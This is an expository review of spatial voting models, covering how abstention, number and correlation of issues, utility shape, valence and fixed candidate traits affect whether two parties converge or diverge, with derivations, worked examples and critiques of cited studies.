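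In other models, abstention allows an equilibrium without separating the parties. Osborne notes that Hinich, Ledyard and Ordeshook showed in the early 1970s that an equilibrium can exist on several issues if citizens may abstain and their chance of voting depends on what the candidates offer. As in probabilistic voting, a candidate can no longer win a whole bloc of voters with a tiny change in platform. If each candidate wants only to beat the other, voters treat the two alike, and there is just one equilibrium, then both must choose the same platform, because otherwise swapping their positions would give a second equilibrium. To separate the candidates, the model would need another assumption, such as that candidates care more about their own vote than their lead, or that voters favour one party for other reasons.

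James Adams, Samuel Merrill and Bernard Grofman added loyal partisans to a model with abstention. According to Wolf and Meir, they fitted the model to surveys from five US presidential elections between 1980 and 2000. In each election, the main candidates had an electoral incentive to move apart, and the incentive was stronger when the two parties' supporters disagreed more.

### Making everyone vote

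In *Moving toward the Median*, Oprea, Martin and Brennan (2024) argue for compulsory voting on the grounds that it would bring parties closer together. They adapt two existing models of party competition and find that polarization falls in both when turnout rises, because extreme voters can no longer threaten to abstain.

Suppose abstainers in Wolf and Meir's simplest case had to pay a fine worth $f$, on the same scale as the cost of voting. The distance between the candidates would then be $(1-f)/2$. A fine worth half the highest voting cost would reduce the distance from 0.5 to 0.25, and a fine equal to the highest cost would make everyone vote and bring both candidates to the median.

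Compulsory voting raises turnout by 7 to 10 percentage points without enforcement and by 14.5 to 18.5 with it, according to research that Oprea and colleagues cite. They therefore recommend real penalties, and expect the largest effect in countries with majoritarian elections, moderate turnout and a state able to enforce the rule. They accept that some people would spoil their ballots and others might vote without much thought, which would weaken the effect. Their case is based mainly on the models, so it depends on the assumption that parties now stay apart to keep their more extreme supporters voting.

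## Whether adding issues pulls parties apart when voters can stay home

In the satisficing model, two parties that want as many votes as possible move apart on a single issue if voters' tolerance is low enough. Yang and colleagues simulated the model with two issues in a supplement to their paper. Opinions on each issue follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other, so voters are spread the same way in every direction from the center. Voters' tolerance is 0.2 for both parties, which repeatedly change their position on one issue or the other to win more votes.

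The parties ended up on opposite sides of a circle around the centre. Voters are spread the same way in every direction from the centre, so the parties' places on the circle depend on where they started. They may disagree about both issues or only one. When voters had a large tolerance, both parties went to the centre, as they do with one issue.

The circle's radius is 0.28. On a single issue, parties with the same tolerance stand 0.30 from the centre, so the second issue brings them slightly closer together. It also cuts turnout from 36 to 7 per cent of the electorate. *Beyond the Median Voter* (Venegeroles, 2025) extended the model to any number of issues and concluded that extra issues draw parties towards the centre.

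### When parties leave the centre

Suppose there are $n$ unrelated issues and opinions are equally spread on each. Take that spread as the unit of distance, let $\sigma$ be the parties' tolerance, and write $b = 1 + 1/\sigma^2$, so that a low tolerance means a large $b$. The share of the electorate that accepts a party at distance $u$ from the centre is

$$S = b^{-n/2}\,e^{-u^2/(2(1+\sigma^2))}.$$

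If the rival is equally far out on the opposite side, the share that accepts both parties is

$$B = (2b-1)^{-n/2}\,e^{-u^2/\sigma^2}.$$

People who accept both choose at random, so each party's vote is $S - B/2$.

Now let one party take a small step further out. It loses some of the people who accept it, because it is leaving the place where voters are most numerous. This loss occurs at the rate $Su/(1+\sigma^2)$. But the party also shares fewer voters with its rival, which wins it votes at the rate $Bu/(2\sigma^2)$. The step pays if

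$$\frac{B}{S} > \frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2} = \frac{2}{b}.$$

The left side is the fraction of a party's acceptors who would accept the rival too. When both parties are next to the centre, it equals $(b/(2b-1))^{n/2}$. Substituting this and squaring both sides gives the condition for the parties to separate:

$$b^{n+2} > 4(2b-1)^n.$$

For one issue this is the familiar threshold of 0.807. For two issues the critical value of $b$ is exactly $2+\sqrt2$, which corresponds to a tolerance of 0.644. Venegeroles expresses the threshold as the share of the electorate each party must expect to win at the centre to stay there.

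| Issues | Critical tolerance | Votes per party at that tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.807 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.644 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.513 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.412 | 1.8% |

Each additional issue lowers the critical tolerance by about a fifth. The vote threshold falls much faster, because every new issue gives people another reason to reject both parties. Venegeroles writes that with three or more issues the parties seek the centre, as in the median voter theorem, but this is true only if their tolerance is above 0.513. At the tolerance of 0.2 used in the two-issue simulation, they would stay apart with as many as seven issues.

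If one party stays at the centre, the other gains by leaving when tolerance is below a threshold. This threshold also falls as issues are added, from about 0.51 with one issue to 0.41 with two and 0.33 with three. So by this stricter test too, adding issues widens the range of tolerances at which neither party gains by leaving the centre.

### A tolerance of 0.6

If the parties do separate, each stands at a distance $\mu^*$ from the centre, where

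$$(\mu^*)^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sigma^2+1}{\sigma^2+2}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{b^{n+2}}{4(2b-1)^n}\right].$$

With a tolerance of 0.6, $b$ is 3.78 and $2/b$ is 53 per cent. The parties therefore leave the centre if more than 53 per cent of the people who accept one party there would also accept the other.

| Issues | Share of acceptors who accept both at the centre | Each party's distance from the centre | Turnout |
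|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.39 | 72% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.19 | 38% |
| 3 | 44% | 0 | 21% |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | 12% |

A party that moves a given distance from the centre loses the same fraction of the voters who accept it, however many issues there are. But as issues are added, two parties with the same platform share a smaller fraction of these voters, because the typical voter who accepts one party disagrees with it about more things and is therefore less likely to accept the other. With three issues, most voters who accept one party already reject its rival, so a party that moved away would win back too few shared votes to make up for leaving the centre, where voters are most concentrated.

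### What stays the same when an issue is added

The comparison assumes that voters tolerate the same total distance from a party on four issues as on one. If their tolerance instead falls as issues are added, and equals 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of issues, the parties stay apart with up to four issues, and adding a second issue more than doubles the distance between them.

| Issues | Tolerance | Distance between the parties | Turnout |
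|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0 | under 1% |

Turnout this low is a good reason to doubt that tolerance shrinks so fast. But low turnout is also a problem when tolerance is constant. In the earlier example, the parties converge when there are three or four issues, but most voters stay home. When voters are distributed in a round hill, 68 per cent are within one standard deviation of the centre on one issue, but only 39 per cent on two and 9 per cent on four. So if voters' tolerance is fixed, a party at the centre attracts fewer of them as issues are added.

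Voters might instead judge a party by its typical disagreement with them per issue. The total distance they tolerate then grows with the square root of the number of issues. A tolerance of 0.6 on one issue becomes 0.85 on two, well above the threshold, so the parties meet at the centre. Turnout is 57 per cent with two issues and 54 per cent with three. This version gives more believable turnout and strengthens Venegeroles's conclusion.

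With two issues, the parties in this model separate only when fewer than about 41 per cent of the electorate vote, and with three, only when fewer than about 15 per cent do. If opinions were unrelated and equally spread on three issues, the model would put the parties of any normal democracy at the centre.

### Issues that go together

Opinions on different issues are often correlated. The distribution of voters is then stretched in one direction, and the parties separate along it because that is where voters differ most. With two issues, each with a spread of 1, and parties with a tolerance of 0.6, each party stands 0.19 from the centre if the issues are unrelated, 0.41 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.50 if it is 0.8.

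The last two distances are greater than the 0.39 for a single issue. When people who disagree about taxes also tend to disagree about immigration, the second issue puts them further apart without adding anything they might agree on. In this model, adding an issue moves the parties apart if it divides the same people in the same way, and moves them together if it cuts across the old division. Venegeroles makes a similar distinction between the number of topics people discuss and the *effective dimension*, the number of independent axes needed to describe opinions after accounting for correlations. An issue on which nearly everyone agrees also has little effect, because it hardly changes the fraction of acceptors that the parties share.

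Correlation between issues can also make the party nearer the centre of a bell curve lose when some people abstain, as Hinich and Ordeshook noticed in *Abstentions and Equilibrium in the Electoral Process*. That party always wins when everyone votes. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and people vote only for a party very close to them. A party 1 unit from the centre along the ridge has almost four times as many voters around it as a party 0.8 units from the centre at right angles to the ridge.

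### Voters who treat identical parties alike

In the satisficing model, whether a voter accepts one party is independent of whether they accept the other, even when both offer the same platform. A voter with a 50 per cent chance of accepting that platform may accept it from one party and reject it from the other. This independence seems odd in a model where only policy matters, and the effect of adding issues depends on it.

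Suppose instead that each voter has a personal limit and accepts every party within it. The limits vary so that the probability of accepting a party at any given distance is the same as before, and people who accept both parties still choose at random. The number of issues then has no effect on how far apart the parties stand. With a tolerance of 0.6, each party settles 0.39 from the centre, whether there is one issue or twenty.

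The shape of the satisfaction function keeps extra issues from affecting whether the parties move apart. If the parties differ only along one line, voters' disagreement with them in every other direction reduces turnout by the same proportion among voters between the parties and voters outside them. A party that moves therefore gains and loses fewer votes, but the ratio of gains to losses stays the same.

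The same thing happens if voters consider only the nearer party and vote for it with the probability given by the satisfaction function. Each party stands 0.33 from the centre for any number of issues. Campbell and Ackland simulated such voters with a slightly different turnout function, and found that abstention alone had a small effect on the distance between two parties, with either one issue or two.

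An extra issue can even push parties outwards when all voters support the nearer party only if it is within the same fixed distance. Hinich and Ordeshook (1970), in *Plurality Maximization vs Vote Maximization*, studied this rule with one issue. Parties that want as many votes as possible meet at the centre only if voters at that distance from it are less than half as numerous as voters at the centre. If voters' positions follow a bell curve, the distance must be above 1.18 standard deviations. As it falls below that, the parties first move apart and later move back in, as they do in the satisficing model.

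The same calculation gives a critical limit of 1.40 for two unrelated issues and 1.59 for three. With a limit of 1.3, the parties therefore share the centre when there is one issue and leave it when there are two. A party's outer boundary is a single point with one issue, but with two it is half a circle, and the voters along it matter more relative to those on the line between the parties.

The effect of adding unrelated issues therefore depends on how voters decide whether a party is acceptable. Adding them brings parties together if voters judge each party independently, makes no difference if voters' personal limits vary in the way described above, and drives parties apart if all voters have the same sharp limit.

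### Parties that want to win

All these parties try to maximize their own votes. If they try to maximize their margin of victory instead, the number of issues matters much less. In the satisficing model, people who accept both parties split evenly between them, so a party's lead is the number of people who accept it minus the number who accept its rival. Each party therefore does best at the position that the most people accept. In an electorate with a single symmetrical peak, that position is the centre, for any tolerance and any number of issues.

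Hinich and Ordeshook had proved a more general result in 1969. In their model, people who vote choose the nearer party, and people are less likely to vote the further away that party is. If voters' positions are distributed symmetrically around a single peak, parties that maximize their lead have exactly one equilibrium, with both at the voters' average position. The proof covers any number of issues and almost any way turnout might fall with distance.

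They thought that maximizing the lead was the right assumption for close elections, but that maximizing votes made more sense for a minor party in a state dominated by its rival, where the patronage it received often depended on its total vote. On this view, extra issues matter most to party positions when the parties are not really competing to win.

### Two camps of voters

Venegeroles also placed voters in two equal clusters on opposite sides of the centre. The distance from the centre to each cluster, measured in the cluster's standard deviations, indicates how divided the electorate is. Venegeroles (2024), in the first version of *Beyond the Median Voter*, notes that the two clusters still merge into a single peak when this distance is 1 or less. The table gives the votes each party must expect at the centre to stay there.

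| Issues | No division | Clusters 2.2 from the centre | Clusters extremely far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 44% | 46% |
| 2 | 21% | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The figures change much more from row to row than from column to column. Venegeroles concludes that division among voters is secondary, and that with enough dimensions the parties would grow more alike even if voters formed two camps.

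These thresholds depend on a special assumption about tolerance. Venegeroles looks for the point at which the two parties' positions merge at the centre from every direction at once. When voters form two clusters, this happens only if tolerance differs between issues in exactly the right proportion. For two issues and clusters 2.2 from the centre, voters must be about four times as tolerant on the issue that divides the clusters (2.5) as on the other (0.6).

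If voters have the same tolerance on every issue, adding issues has very little effect on whether the parties leave the centre. Suppose the two camps differ only on the first issue, and again stand 2.2 from the centre. The parties leave the centre if tolerance is below 2.78 with one issue, 2.71 with two and 2.65 with three. This threshold never falls below 2, however many issues are added. When tolerance is below 2, a party becomes acceptable to more voters by moving towards either camp, even if it ignores its rival, and adding issues on which the camps agree does not change that.

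If the added issues divide the same camps, the electorate becomes more split. Campbell and Ackland point out that opinion can have one peak on each issue but two peaks when the issues are taken together. For example, two clusters of voters that are each 0.9 from the centre on one issue overlap enough to form one peak. If they are also 0.9 from the centre on a second issue, they are 1.27 from it overall and form two peaks. When everyone voted in their simulations, four parties moved to the peaks of such an electorate, but two parties still met at the centre.

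### Can a model show that fewer dimensions cause polarization?

Venegeroles tries to explain why American parties have moved apart since the 1970s, even though the evidence that voters did the same is disputed and the number of political topics has grown. Venegeroles proposes that opinions on those topics have become so correlated that politics now has only one or two effective dimensions. Testing whether this has happened requires survey data, but Venegeroles writes that the results "definitively confirm the causal connection" between polarization and the loss of dimensions.

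The results cannot confirm that, because they only show what follows if voters and parties behave as the equations assume, and the paper does not test those assumptions against any election. Even small changes to the assumptions, such as giving each voter a personal limit, remove the effect. Venegeroles acknowledges that comparing the vote thresholds with real results requires allowing for abstention and minor parties, and measuring the issues and dimensions separately for each election.

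The 2024 version gave a different explanation, linking the number of dimensions to *affective polarization*, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards the other. The theory was that hostility reduces many disputes to a contest between "us" and "them". But the model doesn't include hostility, and Venegeroles only interpreted a low number of dimensions as a sign of it. The 2025 version uses the term "effective dimension" instead.

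Venegeroles also offers an intuitive argument about "purists", people who are on the same side of every issue. If voters are spread evenly over all the combinations of sides, everyone is a purist when there is one issue, half are when there are two, and a quarter are when there are three, so parties would have less reason to appeal to them as issues are added. But purists have no special role in the equations for a round electorate. Someone at (1, 1) is as far from the centre as someone at (1, −1), and a party gains as much by moving towards one as towards the other. The shrinking overlap between the parties' acceptors keeps the parties at the centre.

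Comparisons between countries might help to test the model. If turnout falls because tolerance has dropped from a high level, the model predicts that the parties will move apart, but if it falls because unrelated issues have been added, they should move together. Campbell and Ackland compared average turnout with an index of polarization in 85 countries between 1993 and 2020, and found a correlation of −0.22. Countries with lower turnout were slightly more polarized, which fits falling tolerance better than added issues. But turnout accounts for only about 5 per cent of the differences in polarization between countries, and Wolf and Meir proved in their one-issue model that stronger alienation can push candidates apart without changing turnout.

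## The view that voters' tastes and party reputations separate parties

Two parties can adopt different platforms even if everybody votes. Some theorists attribute the gap to how quickly a voter's dislike of a platform grows with its distance from the policy the voter prefers. Others attribute it to the parties' reputations, or to traits that a party cannot change.

### How dislike grows with distance

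A voter's *utility* from a platform is how much the voter likes it. Utility is *concave* if each further step from the voter's ideal point lowers it more than the last, and *convex* if each further step lowers it less, so that all distant positions seem about equally bad.

Suppose a voter at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100 gets a utility of 1 from a platform at 0 and a utility of 0 from a platform at 100. A platform at 50 might then give this voter 0.75 if utility is concave and 0.25 if it is convex. If a right-wing party moves from 100 to 50, the voter gains 0.75 in the concave case but only 0.25 in the convex case. A voter at 100, who agreed with the party completely before it moved, loses 0.25 in the concave case and 0.75 in the convex case.

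The shape makes no difference if each voter is certain to support the nearer party, because the voter at 0 prefers 50 to 100 either way. It matters under probabilistic voting, where a bigger difference in utility makes a voter more likely to support the party they prefer.

In this example, 40 per cent of voters are at 0, 20 per cent at 50 and 40 per cent at 100, and the left party stays at 0. A voter who gets equal utility from both parties has a 50 per cent chance of supporting the right party. That chance rises by 40 percentage points for each extra unit of utility the voter gets from the right party compared with the left, and falls by 40 points for each unit less. The table shows the chance before and after the right party moves to the middle.

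| Voters | Right party at 100 | At 50, concave utility | At 50, convex utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 (40% of voters) | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| At 50 (20%) | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| At 100 (40%) | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| All voters | 50% | 60% | 48% |

The move wins the election if utility is concave but loses it if utility is convex, because the party then gives up more votes in its own camp than it gains everywhere else.

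Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, proved a general version of this. When two candidates compete under probabilistic voting for an electorate split into camps, their platforms diverge if and only if voters' utility is convex enough. In the three-group example, let $v$ be the score that voters in either camp give the middle position. The parties leave the middle if the share of voters there is below

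$$\frac{1-2v}{3-4v}.$$

For $v=0.25$ this is 25 per cent. It never exceeds a third, however convex utility is, and it falls to zero at $v=0.5$, where each further step from a voter's ideal policy lowers utility by the same amount. So the parties separate only if tastes are convex and few voters are in the middle.

### Several issues with different tastes

Kamada and Kojima also found that, with two or more issues, platforms converge on issues where voters' utility is concave and diverge on those where it is convex. Suppose opinion on taxes and on abortion splits 40–20–40 as before, with concave utility on taxes and convex utility on abortion. If voters add their utility from the two issues, and the chance of a vote rises linearly with the total, then a party's gain from moving on taxes does not depend on its position on abortion. Both parties choose the middle on taxes and move away from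 it on abortion.

A new issue therefore moves the parties apart only if it divides voters into camps and their tastes about it are convex. Kamada and Kojima thought that voters' tastes about economic policy were probably concave, since people avoid financial risks, and that their tastes about moral and religious issues might be convex. Osborne had already doubted whether people's caution with money is evidence about their political tastes. He was also uncomfortable with concave tastes in general, because they imply that extremists care a lot about small differences between moderates.

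Convex tastes explain why parties leave the middle, but they are less good at explaining why parties go to opposite ends. In the example, the right party gets 50 per cent of the vote at 100, and would also get 50 per cent if it joined its rival at 0. There are equilibria with both parties at 0, both at 100, and one at each end. A slight preference for its own side's policy would be enough to keep each party at its own end, but the pursuit of votes alone would not keep it there. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) likewise drops concave utility from a model of probabilistic voting, finds several equilibria and links them to unstable elections.

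Vague promises are a further problem for convergence, because voters with convex tastes would rather risk the worst outcome for a chance at the best than accept the middle. *Strategic Ambiguity with Probabilistic Voting* (Asako 2019) lets candidates promise a gamble over policies instead of a single policy. With $v=0.25$, a platform in the middle gives each camp a utility of 0.25, while an even chance of policy 0 or policy 100 gives each camp 0.5.

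If voters always choose the platform they prefer, the gamble beats the middle but loses to a two-thirds chance of 0 and a one-third chance of 50. Another gamble beats that one, and so on without end. Asako points out that choosing a gamble means choosing two probabilities, so a single issue produces the same kind of cycles as two issues.

Under probabilistic voting an equilibrium exists again, and Asako finds the same threshold, $(1-2v)/(3-4v)$. Below it, if both candidates make the same promise, that promise gives the middle policy zero probability. Promising an even gamble between the extremes can be an equilibrium, as can the fully separated platforms that Kamada and Kojima found. Convex tastes may therefore lead both parties to be equally vague instead of taking distinct positions. Asako suggests Richard Nixon's 1968 claim to have a plan for Vietnam as an example, since American opinion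 on the war was deeply divided.

### Evidence from ballots

Until recently, researchers had almost no evidence about which shape fits voters. Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring*, looked for evidence in cast vote records from the 2020 US general election. These are anonymous files in which counting machines store every choice on a ballot.

Their test relies on voters who are far from both candidates. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, utility is concave. A voter's dissatisfaction then differs by 300 between candidates 10 and 20 units away, and by 1,300 between candidates 60 and 70 units away. So with concave utility, voters should care more about which candidate wins the further they are from both, while with convex utility they should care less. Conevska and Mutlu also considered a *reverse S-shape*, which is concave near the ideal point and convex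 further out, like the bell-shaped satisfaction function in the satisficing model. Voters with this kind of utility care little about the choice when both candidates are very close or very far away, and most when the candidates are in between.

Conevska and Mutlu placed voters on a scale by counting how often each person sided with the Republicans on statewide ballot measures where the two parties took opposite sides. They used ten measures in California and nine in Colorado, and had about 6 million complete records in California and 2.6 million in Colorado. They judged how much people cared by how many left a race blank and by how lopsided the vote was within each group. Everyone in the data had turned out, so the effort of getting to the polls played no part.

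California provided the first test because the top two primary candidates there advance to the general election even if they belong to the same party. In 2020, 21 races for Congress and the state legislature had two Democrats. The more often people had sided with the Republicans on the ballot measures, the more likely they were to leave these races blank. In the two races between Republicans, people who had sided with the Republicans more often were less likely to leave the race blank. This pattern is the opposite of what concave utility implies, and it held separately for people who backed Democrats in every other race, people who backed Republicans in every other race, and people who did neither.

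The second test distinguishes convex utility from reverse S-shaped utility. Conevska and Mutlu compared moderate voters across races between a Democrat and a Republican. They measured each race's polarization by multiplying the Democrat's share among the most Democratic group by the Republican's share among the most Republican group. If both shares are 90 per cent, the index is 0.81.

In races with below-average polarization, a 0.01 rise in the index was associated with a fall in blank votes among moderates of about 0.8 percentage points in California and 0.3 in Colorado. In races with above-average polarization, the same rise was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in California and 0.2 in Colorado. As polarization rose, moderates' votes also became more lopsided and then less so. Of the shapes tested, only the reverse S implies this reversal.

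Conservatives might skip a contest between two Democrats because they know less about the candidates, rather than because the candidates' positions are far from their own. Conevska and Mutlu reply that people who care little about the result have little reason to learn about the candidates, and that a lack of news coverage could hardly explain the second test. But their polarization index is based on votes rather than the candidates' platforms, so it may also reflect how well known the candidates were or how much the race mattered. And because the index varies only between races, the millions of ballots provide far less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

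Conevska and Mutlu also treat their results as evidence against alienation, which should make blank votes rise steadily as candidates move away from moderates. However, alienation combined with concave utility could also produce the fall and later rise in blank votes that they found. Moderates would care more about the difference between the candidates as they moved apart, until both were too far away to be worth voting for. This combination less easily explains why moderates' votes became less lopsided once the candidates were far apart.

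If the reverse S is right, the gap between parties depends on how far the camps are from the middle. With the bell-shaped function, and scores adjusted so that the far end counts as 0, camps one tolerance from the middle give $v = 0.54$, and the parties stay in the middle however few voters are there. Camps 1.5 tolerances from the middle give $v = 0.32$, and the parties leave the middle if fewer than 21 per cent of voters are there.

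### Party reputations

Norman Schofield kept concave utility and dropped the assumption that voters think equally well of the parties. A party's *valence* is its appeal for reasons other than policy, such as a leader's perceived competence. In Schofield's model, voter $i$ with ideal point $x_i$ gets from party $j$ at $z_j$ the utility

$$u_{ij}=\lambda_j-\beta\lVert x_i-z_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

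Here $\lambda_j$ is the party's valence, $\beta$ is the weight voters give to policy, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random term. The random terms are distributed so that voter $i$'s chance of voting for party $j$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda_j-\beta\lVert x_i-z_j\rVert^2}$. Each party tries to win as many votes as possible.

If all parties stand at the voters' average position, policy cancels out and only valence affects the result. Let $\rho$ be the vote share of the party with the lowest valence in that situation, and let $V$ be the variance of voters' ideal points, added up over all the issues. The *convergence coefficient* is

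$$c=2\beta(1-2\rho)V.$$

In *The Mean Voter Theorem*, Schofield (2007) proved that all parties can stay at the average voter's position only if a certain condition holds. Schofield and colleagues (2010) state this condition as $c \le w$, where $c$ depends on valence differences and the variance of opinion, and $w$ is the number of dimensions. The stricter condition $c<1$ is sufficient for any number of dimensions.

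Both conditions come from checking whether the weakest party gains by moving slightly away from the average. It gains by moving in a direction where voters' positions have variance $s^2$ if $2\beta(1-2\rho)s^2$ is above 1. The coefficient $c$ is the sum of these quantities over $w$ directions at right angles to one another. If $c$ is above $w$, at least one of the quantities is above 1, so the party leaves the average. If $c$ is below 1, none of them can be above 1, so it stays.

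A party with low valence leaves the centre because it has few votes to lose on the side it moves away from. Suppose half the voters are at −1 and half at 1 on one issue, and the weaker of two parties gets 25 per cent of each group when both parties stand at 0. With $\beta=1.5$, $c$ is 1.5. If the weaker party moves to 0.5, its support rises to 51 per cent among voters at 1 and falls to 5 per cent among voters at −1, so its total rises to 28 per cent. With $\beta=0.8$, $c$ is 0.8 and the same move reduces its total to 24 per cent.

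Adding a second issue with the same variance of 1, while keeping $\beta=0.8$, raises the total variance to 2 and doubles $c$ to 1.6. This is between the sufficient limit of 1 and the necessary limit of 2, so $c$ alone does not determine whether the weaker party stays. If opinions on the two issues are uncorrelated, the quantity is still 0.8 in every direction, and the party stays. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance along the main axis of disagreement is 1.5 and the quantity in that direction is 1.2, so the party leaves, although $c$ is still 1.6. As in the satisficing model with correlated issues, the outcome depends on whether the new issue divides the same people in the same way.

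With only two parties, this result requires a difference in valence. If the two are equally popular, $\rho$ is one half and $c$ is zero, so neither gains by moving slightly away from the average, no matter how many issues there are or how divided the voters are.

### Whether the stronger party would follow

When the weaker party moves away from the centre, the stronger one has a reason to follow. In the example with $\beta=1.5$, the weaker party's move cuts the stronger party's share from 75 to 72 per cent. The stronger party can regain its 75 per cent by copying its rival's new position, which cancels the policy difference. The weaker party then has a reason to move again. Valence can therefore drive a party out of the centre without producing a stable pair of different platforms.

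With more than two parties, copying one rival no longer determines the vote shares. Schofield reports that an empirical model of the 1996 Israeli election, which had many parties, appears to support the prediction that parties with low valence take positions far from the centre. In statistical models like this one, valence is the average support a party has after accounting for policy distance. It therefore includes support from a loyal religious or ethnic following, which may also affect the party's platform in other ways.

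Schofield's conditions identify only a local equilibrium, so a party at the average voter position might still gain from a large move. Schofield and Ozdemir (2008) extended the theory by letting activist groups give resources to the parties they favour. In their model, a party's reputation depends partly on its platform, and a party may move towards its activists because their support wins it votes from other people.

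### Traits that a party cannot change

All voters value valence, but they may disagree about which candidate's background they prefer. In *Political competition between differentiated candidates*, Krasa and Polborn (2012) modeled two candidates who care only about winning. Each has a fixed trait, such as military experience or a well-known stand on one issue, and chooses policies on the other issues.

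Their condition for convergence is *uniform candidate ranking*. When both candidates offer the same policy, a voter can choose between them only by their traits. The condition holds if the voter would choose the same candidate whatever that shared policy is. Different voters may prefer different candidates, and the usual models of valence and probabilistic voting satisfy the condition. If all voters meet it, the platforms must be identical in any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which a candidate who changes platform alone does worse.

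Suppose candidate A gets 60 per cent whenever A and B offer the same policy. In a strict equilibrium with different platforms, A must get more than 60 per cent, because otherwise A could do at least as well by copying B. By the same reasoning, B must get more than 40 per cent. The two shares would then add up to more than 100 per cent, so no such equilibrium exists. The proof covers any number of issues and any distribution of opinion. It also shows why the chase between a strong and a weak party cannot settle at two different platforms.

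Platforms can differ when a candidate's trait changes which policy voters want from that candidate. In one of Krasa and Polborn's examples, candidate G knows about national security and candidate B knows about social policy. Each can promise to spend on guns or on butter. Suppose 55 per cent of voters prefer guns and 45 per cent prefer butter, but all of them would rather have a competent person carry out the policy. If both candidates promise guns, everyone votes for G, and if both promise butter, everyone votes for B. When G promises guns, B gets 45 per cent by promising butter and nothing by promising guns, so their platforms differ.

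The same can happen when a policy is a matter of degree, such as the size of a budget. If voters want a larger defence budget from a candidate with one outlook on international security than from a candidate with another, the two will propose different budgets, even though both want only to win. The gap between their proposals does not depend on how uncertain they are about voters, but in models of parties with policy goals, better opinion polls reduce that uncertainty and bring the platforms together. Krasa and Polborn suggest using this difference to test which explanation fits real campaigns.

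Abstention can also violate uniform candidate ranking. Suppose a loyal Democrat has an ideal point of 0 and stays home if even the Democratic candidate is too far away. This person votes Democrat if both candidates stand at 0 but may not vote if both stand at 0.5, so the preference between the candidates depends on the policy they share. Krasa and Polborn use this to explain why James Adams and Samuel Merrill found that abstention from alienation can separate candidates, whereas abstention from indifference alone did not.

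Krasa and Polborn proved that a single voter who breaks the condition is enough to produce different platforms in some specially constructed election. In an ordinary election, even many such voters may not separate the candidates, and they have no effect if their votes can never decide the result. The convergence proof also requires that one candidate's gain be the other's loss. Krasa and Polborn note that Alexei Zakharov showed that platforms may diverge without this. The requirement fails when parties care only about their own vote totals and some people abstain.

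### Fixed ideology and one open issue

Many voters see parties' stands on social questions as fixed. *Social Ideology and Taxes in a Differentiated Candidates Framework* (Krasa and Polborn 2014) models two candidates who have fixed ideological positions and compete by choosing a level of government spending. They aim at two groups of swing voters, social conservatives who want more spending and social liberals who want less. A social conservative who wants low spending already agrees with one candidate on both counts and is hard for the other to win over. The spending level that wins the swing voters need not be the one the median voter on spending prefers. In separate work, Krasa and Polborn (2014) used surveys to estimate how far US presidential candidates differed on economic and cultural issues.

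A sharper ideological divide could push parties' spending platforms together or apart. Denter (2026), in *Does Ideological Polarization Lead to Policy Polarization*, models two parties with fixed, opposing positions on an ideological axis. Each can choose any policy on a second axis, where one party prefers 0 and the other prefers 1. The parties care about office and policy, and are unsure of the voter's ideology and of which party has the higher valence. Denter measures ideological polarization by the weight voters and parties give ideology relative to policy.

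When ideology starts to matter, losing becomes worse for each party because a rival with the opposite ideology takes office, so the parties moderate their policies to improve their chances of winning. When ideology matters a great deal, the election result depends mainly on an ideological leaning that the parties cannot predict. Moderation then wins fewer votes, so the parties move back towards the policies they prefer.

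Suppose a party values holding office as much as replacing its rival's favourite policy with its own, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for valence and 0.3 for the voter's ideology. The platforms are 0.32 apart if ideology does not count, 0.29 apart if it counts half as much as policy, and 0.37 apart if it counts five times as much. The gap approaches 0.43 as the weight on ideology relative to policy grows without limit.

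Even when ideology carries no weight, the parties take different positions because they have policy goals and are unsure who will win. Ideology, the fixed axis, only widens or narrows the gap. Denter finds a similar pattern in the United States, where hostility between the two parties' supporters has grown almost continuously since 2000, while the distance between their platforms first fell and then began to rise around 2008. But this evidence comes from one country with one turning point, and other events of those years, including a financial crisis, could have produced the same pattern.

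Denter's results also make it harder to say which party valence should move away from the centre. In Denter's model, a small advantage lets a party move closer to its own favourite policy, so the stronger party is the more extreme one when ideology counts for little. In Schofield's model, the weak parties leave the centre, and Denter notes that several earlier models also made the stronger candidate more moderate. Schofield's parties want only votes, whereas Denter's can give up part of their advantage to get a policy they prefer.

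## The view that parties' aims and number keep them apart

On a single issue, parties with policy goals still converge on the median voter's position if they know where it is and their ideal positions lie on opposite sides of it. Some people argue that this result fails when there is a second issue. Other theorists look for the cause of party divergence in how parties value power, what candidates believe, or competition from additional parties.

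### Preferring the rival to the centre

An article on the website Science 2.0 argues, for general readers, that a second issue can keep parties apart. If two parties stand on opposite sides of the median on one issue, each is closer to the median than to its rival, so each prefers the median policy to its rival's. With two issues, the parties may oppose each other on one and agree on the other, so each party's position can be closer to its rival's platform than to the centre. According to the article, each party would then rather lose to its rival than move to the centre, so both stay where they are.

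The three voters who could not settle on a policy can be used to test this view. A is at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (3, 6), and the natural compromise is (3, 2). Suppose the left party's ideal is (1, 12) and the right party's is (5, 12). The parties disagree about the first issue, and on the second both want far more than any voter does. Their ideals are 4 apart, and each is 10.2 from the compromise, so each party prefers its rival's ideal to the compromise.

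The parties still do not stay at their ideals. If they did, A would vote for the left party, B for the right party, and C would be equally far from both. By moving to (1.1, 12), the left party wins C's vote and the election. It accepts a policy 0.1 from its ideal to avoid an even chance of one 4 away. The right party then has the same reason to move. The argument fails because a party can beat its rival without going all the way to the centre.

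Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, study two candidates who care only about which policy is enacted and know how everyone will vote. They prove that, with any number of issues, both candidates offer the same platform in any equilibrium where neither offers her own ideal policy.

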